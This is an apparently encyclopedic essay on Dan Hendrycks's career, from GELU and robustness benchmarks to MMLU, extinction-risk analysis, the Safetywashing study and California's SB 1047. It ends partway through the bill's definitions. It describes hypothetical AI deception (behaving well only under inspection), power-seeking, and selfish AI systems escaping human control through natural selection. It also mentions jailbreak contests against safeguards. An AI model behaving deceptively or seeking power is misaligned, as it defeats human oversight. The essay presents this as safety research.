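# Dan Hendrycks: from machine-learning robustness research to AI-risk advocacy and strategy

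## Early research: robustness tests and benchmarks

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit he co-founded in 2022. Engineers know him for GELU, a mathematical function used in many language models, and MMLU, an exam that was a standard benchmark for those models for several years. Outside the field, he is known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. He did most of his early work on robustness and benchmarks as a student, earning a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022.

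A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a network trained on clear photographs is given photographs of a foggy road. Robustness is how well the model keeps working despite such a shift. General capabilities are abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, that make a model better at most tasks. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

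### Why he entered the field

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical Christian household in Marshfield, Missouri. Scharfenberg's 2023 Boston Globe profile, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, called him "an evangelical turned computer scientist". Hendrycks has named *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as one influence on his decision to work on AI safety. Bostrom argued in the book that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control, possibly leading to extinction.

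The earliest evidence of Hendrycks's concern about AI safety is his own recollection. In a September 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said that during his first research internship, in 2016, he wanted to write one ordinary paper "before I get into the safety stuff", to show that he could learn the trade. If he remembers correctly, he had decided to work on safety before he published anything.

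Hendrycks's early papers support his recollection that he was worried about AI risk from the start, though as the head of a safety organisation he has some reason to remember it that way. In October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* linked the problem of knowing when a model is wrong to "AI Safety" by name, although they revised the text until 2018 and may have added the phrase later. By March 2019 he was thanking the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, for a research grant. In 2021, according to TIME's 2023 profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023. The dangers he described in the early papers were accidents and missed diagnoses, so it remains unclear how likely he thought extinction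 was in 2016, but it seems improbable that he became worried only around the time of his public warnings.

### GELU

The ordinary paper is the one that other researchers cite most. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum, x, through an activation function. Without that function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. The usual choice in 2016 was the ReLU, which leaves a positive x unchanged and turns a negative x into zero. Hendrycks disliked the sharp corner at zero. He said in the interview that he had a hunch that machine learning had generally done better with smooth functions than with sharp ones.

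Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, smoothed the corner with a borrowed idea. Dropout, a common training trick, multiplies some neuron outputs by zero at random. They let the odds depend on the input: multiply x by one with probability Φ(x), and by zero otherwise, where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls at or below x. The average result is Φ(x) · x + (1 − Φ(x)) · 0, which gives

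GELU(x) = x · Φ(x).

The GELU maps an input of 1 to about 0.84 and an input of −1 to about −0.16, while the ReLU maps them to 1 and 0. The two functions are nearly the same far from zero.

In their tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a network using the GELU activation function had an error rate of 20.74%, compared with 21.77% for ReLU and 22.98% for ELU, two alternatives. On speech, the error rates were 29.3% for GELU and 29.5% for ReLU, a difference too small to mean much when each figure was the median of five runs. GELU was later widely adopted. The best-known models that use it are the language models BERT and GPT, according to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025). Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that GELU and a close relative from the same paper had become the main activation functions in leading models.

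GELU contributes to general capabilities because it helps a network learn almost any task, whatever its purpose. Nothing in it specifically makes a model safer, although Hendrycks and his coauthor found that digit classifiers using GELU withstood noisy inputs at least as well as those using the other activation functions tested. Hendrycks has made the same distinction, saying that after that first week he knew he could "do capabilities" and moved on to safety. He also says he does not know why GELU works better. In his view, people succeed in deep learning by trying things and checking the score, and he spent most of his next work building better ways to score models.

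### Strange inputs and damaged pictures

One of Hendrycks's earliest safety papers, published with Gimpel in October 2016, proposed a baseline method for detecting wrong answers and inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier normally ends by turning its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The method flags an input as unfamiliar, or an answer as probably wrong, when the highest of those probabilities is low. That probability is a bad measure of confidence on its own (a digit-reading network gave pure noise an average of 91%), but it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

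A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 scored a familiar picture above an unfamiliar scene in 95% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For telling words in news articles from words in weblogs, the figure was only 61%. Other methods soon did better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Yet *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, still describes the simple method as a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

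An image classifier may fail to recognize a familiar object when the picture is poor, as in a photograph of a dog in a snowstorm. Most robustness research at the time concerned adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters very slightly to force an error. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University set out to measure the effect of ordinary image damage instead. Their 2018 paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, introduced the benchmark ImageNet-C and a set of icons for testing unfamiliar styles. The 2019 version that replaced it, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, omitted the icons.

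ImageNet is a standard test of object recognition with 1,000 classes. The two researchers took its validation photographs and damaged them by program in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital faults: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, for a total of 75 corruptions. The protocol discourages training on them because the aim is to test how well a network handles corruptions absent from its training data.

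Fog hides more objects than a change of brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mix easy corruptions with hard ones. For each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add up a network's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types of corruption. AlexNet's score is 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. A second measure, the relative error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only how much the corruption worsens the network's performance.

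In an invented example, a new network misclassifies 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of foggy pictures at the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 65, 75, 80, 88 and 92%. These rates add up to 300 and 400, so the new network's corruption error is 75%. On clean pictures, the new network's error rate is 25% and AlexNet's is 45%. Subtracting the clean rate from each of the five foggy rates leaves a total of 175 for both networks, so the relative error is 100%. The new network is better at recognising objects, but fog raises its error rate by the same average amount as AlexNet's.

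The first real results looked much like that.

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 nearly halved AlexNet's error rate on clean images, but its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's when the images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed robustness itself. The newer designs lower in the table did improve it, and within each family the larger network was more robust. This is awkward for a safety benchmark, because a company that enlarges its networks for commercial reasons will also raise its robustness score, and a researcher who wants a better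 score has a reason to build a larger network.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for omitting occlusions, translations and rotations, and introduces a benchmark intended to include more of the conditions cameras meet in practice. ImageNet-P, a companion test to ImageNet-C, partly addresses the criticism with short sequences in which an image gradually slides, turns or changes size. It measures how often a network's top prediction changes between frames. For one ResNet-18, the prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time as the scale shifted. Occlusion appears only in an extra "spatter" corruption meant for tuning.

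Hendrycks and colleagues next developed AugMix (2019), a training method that blends randomly distorted copies of each image and penalises the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same image. They also compiled ImageNet-A (2019), a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard network had misclassified, and ImageNet-R (2020), a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

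### MMLU and the exam format

While Hendrycks was building the ETHICS dataset (2020), which tests whether a model can predict how most people would morally judge everyday scenarios, language models began to do passably at it. He wanted something harder, so he turned to law questions and then, as he told The Cognitive Revolution, to "pretty much any exam that people give humans".

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. Each prompt contains up to five solved examples, followed by a new question with four options. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts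 as its answer.

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that Hendrycks co-created. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did no better than chance, while the full model, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had tuned on other question sets, scored 48.9%, so size alone did not determine performance. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The paper's estimate for experts, 89.8%, is less precise than the decimal suggests, because it combines the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile, for exams that publish them, with educated guesses for the rest.

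GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Its average confidence differed from its actual accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues worried most about the near-chance results on law and morality, because they thought future models would need to know what is legal and ethical.

According to Hendrycks, language researchers were cool towards MMLU at first, fearing that it would reward memorising the internet over understanding English. Developers adopted it anyway, and by September 2024 the best models scored in the high 80s. Hendrycks expected the test to saturate at around 90%, and OpenAI's o1 models passed that mark the same autumn. At scores this high, mistakes in the answer key begin to matter. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, and found errors in more than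 half of the virology questions it checked.

Hendrycks doubts that the models had simply seen the answers. The subjects that were hard for models two years earlier, such as professional law, were still the hard ones, whereas memorising all the answers would have made every subject about equally easy. This is a fair argument against wholesale memorisation, but it is weaker against subtler tuning on similar questions, which he concedes some labs do.

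The weak science scores led him to develop MATH (2021), a benchmark of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. APPS (2021) contains 10,000 programming problems and grades a model's code by running it against test cases. Like MMLU, which Hendrycks has described as a guide for frontier development, these benchmarks measure general capabilities. They are therefore useful for anticipating future capabilities, but they also give every laboratory a score to improve.

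Hendrycks has also built tests for behavior and abilities he hopes models won't show. MACHIAVELLI (2023) puts a model through choose-your-own-adventure games and records whether it lies to or exploits other characters while pursuing its reward. For a project on bioweapons, described in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, virology doctoral students from Harvard and MIT photographed their own laboratory work, and the model has to say what to do next. He wants scores on this test to stay low, because a model that scored high could coach an untrained person in making a virus.

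### Humanity's Last Exam and a score for AGI

With models nearing the top score on MMLU, Hendrycks and Scale AI, a data company he later advised, invited specialists to submit the hardest questions they could write. He had found it nearly impossible to get a large dataset from a few experts, so the plan was to ask many people for one or two questions each, with prizes totalling between about $500,000 and $1 million. Existing models had to get each question wrong, and experts had to find it difficult too. The organisers kept some questions private to catch developers who trained on the public ones. The resulting benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in January 2025, and its public set was eventually fixed at 2,500 questions.

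Every model in the first results answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, which is where Hendrycks had said he wanted the scores to start. The organisers had removed questions that current models could answer, which guaranteed much of this result and makes the opening scores a poor measure of the models' general knowledge. The rise since then is more informative. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without outside tools.

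This exam's answer key has also been questioned. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 and concluded that roughly 30% of the answers may be wrong. According to Prometheus Root's *Dan Hendrycks*, an unsigned profile, the exam's makers partly confirmed the finding and promised to keep revising the exam. Questions at the edge of knowledge are hard to check because few people can answer them. If FutureHouse is right, someone who answered every question in those subjects correctly would be marked wrong on roughly 30% of them.

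Hendrycks said that an exam of this kind tests closed questions, and that a model could pass it without being able to act on its own. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), which he wrote with co-authors including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, proposes a broader measure. Its abstract, on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people in the field often use but rarely define, as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory, count for 10% each. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with almost no points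 for storing new long-term memories.

The total depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally. A score of 57% could mislead readers into thinking a system is a little over halfway, when a system that cannot retain what it learned yesterday may be unfit for most jobs however well it does on the other nine abilities. A more basic doubt is whether the theory applies to language models. Psychologists found its categories by seeing which abilities rise and fall together across people, and nobody has shown that abilities vary together in the same way in a language model. The breakdown by ability seems more useful than the total score because it shows where a model is weak.

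### Robustness as one problem of four

Hendrycks explained the purpose of the testing in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. They divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and a fourth area they later called systemic safety. In a later talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks described the four areas in terms of hazards. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means identifying them, and alignment means making the model itself less hazardous, so that less goes wrong if the other controls fail. Systemic safety deals with the model's surroundings, including the quality of the institutions that handle AI.

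His own work fit under three of these headings, with ImageNet-C under robustness, the 2016 baseline under monitoring, and ETHICS, more loosely, under alignment. He had no benchmark for systemic safety. The scheme also made robustness, his speciality, only one problem among several, since a network could classify every foggy photograph correctly and still pursue the wrong goal or be used recklessly by its owner. A year later, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), he asked how research of every kind affects the risk of extinction.

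## The turn to extinction risk, 2022 to 2023

By 2022, much AI safety research aimed to reduce existential risk, but researchers had no agreed way to judge whether a project did. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed one based largely on the methods engineers use to keep chemical plants and aircraft safe. They described the hazards as speculative and the risk as "often thought low probability", with some estimates in single-digit percentages for the next century. Less than a year later, Hendrycks put his own estimate above 80%.

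### Borrowing from safety engineering

The guide begins with a formula that splits a risk into parts:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A company can reduce the risk of a chemical leak by using milder chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the same formula to the four areas of safety research. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard from the model itself. Systemic safety works on all three.

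They then divided the product by a fourth term, the ability to cope. If people lost control of a very powerful system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would have no upper limit. Nobody can measure these terms for a future AI system, so the formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation.

A second tool measures reliability in "nines". If p is the probability that a system works, it has

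k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines of reliability, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. With most machines, engineers can stop at some acceptable level. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that no level is good enough for a catastrophe that can happen only once, and that each further nine would, on a simple model of random disasters, make civilisation last ten times longer on average.

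They also adopted modern engineers' distrust of the single "root cause". Accidents in complex systems result from many conditions, such as production pressure, a weak safety culture, or operators who have stopped listening to alarms. A researcher therefore does not have to show that a project blocks one particular route to disaster. This standard is realistic but lenient, because researchers can claim some indirect benefit for almost any project.

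The guide lists eight hazards:

| Hazard | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Weaponisation | States or malicious individuals use AI for cyberattacks or chemical weapons |
| Enfeeblement | People hand over so many tasks that they can no longer govern themselves |
| Eroded epistemics | Personalised disinformation damages a society's ability to reason |
| Proxy misspecification | A system pursues a measurable stand-in for what people value, such as watch time |
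| Value lock-in | A small group uses AI to make its own values permanent |
| Emergent functionality | Models develop abilities or goals that nobody expected |
| Deception | A system behaves well only under inspection, as Volkswagen's engines did |
| Power-seeking | A system gathers power because power helps with almost any goal |

From the start, Hendrycks's case for extinction risk rested as much on how people and institutions would use AI as on what AI would do by itself. The risks he described included weaponisation, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in, none of which requires an AI to turn against its makers.

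### The rule about capabilities

A more intelligent model can be safer, because it makes fewer mistakes, or more dangerous, because it can do more harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore concluded that safety researchers should not count a general gain in intelligence as progress. They called such a gain a capabilities externality when it was a side effect of safety work. They proposed that researchers measure a method's effect on both a safety metric and an indicator of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet. In their view, the method should improve safety by more than the gain in capabilities alone would, and the most cautious researchers should leave capabilities unchanged.

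Their worked example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing unfamiliar inputs, which Hendrycks had studied since 2016. They plotted image classifiers by accuracy and by skill at detecting anomalies, and found that more accurate models usually detect them better. If a team switches to a more accurate network and its detection score rises by about as much as that trend predicts, the team has made no special contribution to safety under the rule. If a second team keeps its network and adds a better detector, which raises the detection score without changing accuracy, it has improved the balance between safety and capabilities. The plot showed that such improvements were possible.

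The rule counted against some popular safety work. Companies were training language models on people's preferences, but users prefer smarter models, so this training can amount to making models smarter. Research on truthfulness has a similar problem when it mainly makes models more accurate.

Some researchers argued that they needed more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many neglected problems needed no such models, and that the rest of the field would supply better ones anyway. That answer works for a researcher who can wait, but it is less convincing for a hazard like deception, which may be hard to study in a model too weak to deceive anyone. Some companies claimed they had to win the AI race because their motives were the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that a lasting lead was highly doubtful and that the money might do more good in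 safety research.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in the same year as the paper, adopted the rule as policy. On its *Research Projects* page, it commits not to pursue work that makes models safer by improving their general capabilities. To build the field, it runs the workshops, competitions and fellowships described in *Field Building Projects*, and it offers safety researchers free use of a *Compute Cluster* with 80 A100 processors, chips that companies use to train large models.

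### Testing the safety tests

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied the same thinking to benchmarks. Hendrycks supplied the idea and co-wrote the paper, which uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety.

The team first collected each model's results on 12 capabilities tests and arranged them in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stopped tests with widely spread scores from dominating. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If B is the rescaled table and PC₁ the list of weights, then

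capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models.

Finally, the team scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse order. The team treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

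| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9 |
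| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5 |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capabilities. The result could depend on the formula used. The Brier score, a common measure of how well models' confidence matches their accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because a model can improve its score just by answering more questions correctly. Another measure, RMS calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

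Some of Hendrycks's own tests did badly, including ETHICS and ImageNet-A, his set of difficult photographs. Scores on ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The team deserves credit for publishing these figures. They also noted that early research on corrupted images had used metrics that adjusted for a model's general ability, but that later researchers had gradually stopped using them.

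A high correlation with capabilities suggests that a safety property will probably improve as companies build larger models, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere, even if the property is important. WMDP tests knowledge and then inverts the score, so it is about as closely tied to capabilities as QuALITY is. A company cannot use it to present a bigger model as safer, which is what the team wanted, but it hardly measures something separate from capabilities.

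### His own record under the rule

Ren and colleagues included MMLU and MATH among the 12 benchmarks in their capabilities score, and GELU is also a general improvement. Some of Hendrycks's best-known work therefore advanced capabilities by his own standard.

All three came before Hendrycks and Mazeika published the rule, but Humanity's Last Exam came after it. Hendrycks concedes the point about GELU, but doesn't answer it, when he remarks that he spent a week on "capabilities" before turning to safety. *Safetywashing* contains a better defence of the benchmarks. A benchmark sets up a competition among developers, but it also provides information about what models can do, which can guide policy. A government that wants to know when models become dangerous needs some such measure, even if companies also train towards it.

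Hendrycks's account of AI progress also helps his case, although he did not offer it as a defence. He told The Cognitive Revolution that data and computing power mattered far more than new algorithms, and that among openly available models the correlation between computing power and benchmark performance was roughly 95%. If he is right, GELU probably sped up the arrival of powerful AI only a little. The argument applies less well to MMLU, because a popular benchmark can influence how companies use their data and computing power.

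### Working from the top down

The technical research Hendrycks preferred after 2022 mostly tried to control what a model does without making it smarter. Representation engineering, which he and his colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the pattern of activity across a whole network. Researchers give a model pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as honesty, and compare the resulting activity. The difference is a direction in the network that represents honesty. They can then measure how strongly the model's activity points in that direction, or push it further that way.

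Circuit breakers (2024) use the same approach to block harmful answers. The developers find the pattern that accompanies harmful output and train the network to scramble its activity whenever that pattern appears, so the answer comes out as nonsense. In September 2024, Hendrycks described a contest in which several hundred people tried to break the safeguards of 25 models. After about three days and perhaps 20,000 attempts, nobody had broken the three models with circuit breakers, while the others had failed quickly. Hendrycks, who had helped found Gray Swan AI, which sells such protection, said he would not be surprised if someone succeeded the next day. He also pointed out that the contest allowed only single prompts, a serious limitation because real attackers can keep a conversation going.

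The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP, 2024) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in an attack. Its developers also published a method for removing such knowledge from a model while keeping most of the rest.

Hendrycks was much less hopeful about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up by working out what individual neurons and small circuits do. He compared it to studying psychology through particle physics. He also said that doctors know a good deal about the body's mechanisms but still have to test drugs on people. In May 2025, he and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in the magazine AI Frontiers. They argued that years of effort had produced little of practical use, and that a large model may be too complex to explain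 briefly enough for a person to understand.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, had already answered Hendrycks by pointing out that Anthropic's researchers also ended up with directions they could monitor or adjust. They were using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into millions of separate features. Hendrycks welcomed this, but thought those researchers had moved towards his level of analysis, and he questioned whether sparse autoencoders improved results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he hoped that interpretability could detect most problems in a model by 2027.

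Anthropic's interpretability team later shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, which supports Hendrycks's criticism of the original ambition. But Lindsey also reported good progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic was already building monitors on such tools, though it did not yet trust them as a main safeguard. This makes Hendrycks's harsher claim, that the research had little practical value, look weaker.

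### The argument from natural selection

In March 2023, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gave a more general reason to expect trouble. He later laid the argument out in lecture slides with the same title (2024). In outline, it runs:

1. Natural selection works on any systems that vary and compete, including artificial ones.
2. It tends to favour selfish behaviour over altruism towards other species.
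3. Competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and people will lose control to them.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour, not feelings. A selfish system does what helps it, or systems like it, persist and spread, with little regard for people.

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complained that Hendrycks had offered a series of verbal arguments where a formal model would have helped. He wrote that such a model should account for people buying and recommending the AI systems that please them, at least early on. It should also allow people to reward AI systems for good work, as employers reward staff.

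In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich developed a similar objection at length. They accepted that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but thought it closer to domestication, because breeders and buyers look ahead and choose the traits they want, which could include docility and obedience. They argued that the more that people direct the process, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that evolution produced in the wild. But they agreed with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems went "feral" and reproduced without human control.

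The disagreement is therefore mostly about who does the selecting and for how long. Domestication is a strong reply while buyers can see what they are choosing and can refuse it without losing much. It is weaker if a system can fake docility, or if a company that keeps humans in charge loses to one that does not. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Hendrycks did not show how strong the competition would have to be.

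Maarten Boudry wrote in *The Selfish Machine*, an online summary of the paper, that he was much less worried about AI than Simon Friederich was. But in his later essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry called Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and considered it a better reason for concern than the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power.

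In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure what AI systems value by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether the choices fitted a consistent scale of value. Larger models were more consistent, and some of the implied values were disturbing, such as placing different worth on lives in different countries. The main criticism is that the method may create the preferences it is meant to measure. A model that has to choose between two lives cannot answer that they are equal, and small differences in wording can change a model's choices.

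Hendrycks also surveyed the dangers of AI for wider audiences in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) and the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.

### One sentence, hundreds of signatures

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that the hardest part was asking people to sign in the right order. He judged who would sign without seeing other names, who would want to see two or three friends on the list, and who would need seven, then approached them in that order over about a month. He believed sending everyone the same email at once would have failed completely.

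More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed the statement, according to TIME's profile. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also lists the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and the cryptographer Martin Hellman as signatories.

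The statement included no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Company leaders could also sign without promising to do anything differently. Many signatories knew who had signed before them, so the 500 signatures were not all independent judgements. But the list made it much harder to dismiss extinction as a concern that no serious researcher shared.

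Critics concerned with present harms thought the warning misdirected public attention. In the BBC's report on the day, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that current AI was nowhere near capable of causing such disasters and that talk of them drew attention away from nearer problems. Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI was more worried about biased and unaccountable automated decisions. Hendrycks replied that work on today's problems could help with later ones and that the two should not compete. His list of hazards partly supports him, since it includes disinformation and concentrated power, which are already problems. Still, politicians have limited time, and a statement that names only extinction encourages them to give some of it to that risk.

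### From 20% to above 80%

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar disaster. The website If Anyone Builds It quotes Hendrycks as writing in 2023, "my p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past." He added that it had been about 20% two years earlier. The website is meant to persuade readers to take extinction seriously, which is a reason to select high numbers, but Cowen's post confirms that the figure above 80% was public by April 2023. The 20% figure is Hendrycks's recollection of his view in 2021. If it is accurate, his estimate was already much higher than the single-digit ones he and Mazeika cited in 2022.

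Cowen asked how well tested a model should be before the director of a safety organisation announces such a number, and offered to talk Hendrycks down to 79%. The question was fair because the natural selection paper explains why selfish AI might spread but does not yield 80% or any other probability.

In September 2023, TIME reported a more specific prediction. Hendrycks expected countries to enter an AI arms race unless there was strong international coordination, and he gave such a race an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. This appears to be his latest widely reported figure, and it is easy to confuse with the earlier one. His overall probability must lie between his probabilities with and without an arms race. If the probability with a race is exactly 80%, the overall figure can exceed 80% only if the risk is higher without a race, which is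 the opposite of what he believed. He may have lowered his estimate slightly or had a different event in mind, or TIME may have rounded the number.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people define p(doom) differently and often give no time limit. Subject to that caveat, Hendrycks's figure was high even among people who were worried about AI. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes about 20% from Bengio in 2023 and more than 50% from Hinton in 2024. When these estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave 10% and 20% as typical odds, with some far higher.

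Hendrycks told TIME he would have to work at most another 20 years, because by then AI would have either automated his job or killed everyone. He considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor and hoped that governments or international institutions would deal with it.

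## California's SB 1047 and his ties to AI companies

Hendrycks had hoped that governments would deal with the competitive pressure on AI companies, and in 2024 he helped write a bill for that purpose. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature to require the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophes. In California, a bill's co-sponsors are outside groups that help develop it and campaign for it. A press release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, listed three: the youth organisation Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

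Accounts differ on how much of the bill the Action Fund wrote. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, said the fund gave technical advice and Wiener's staff made the final decisions. Critics said the fund effectively wrote the bill. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, credited Hendrycks himself with a big role in the drafting. Hendrycks also defended the bill online and testified for it on 2 July 2024.

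### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of operations, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

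The duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if the act would be a serious enough crime for a person
- other threats to public safety of comparable gravity

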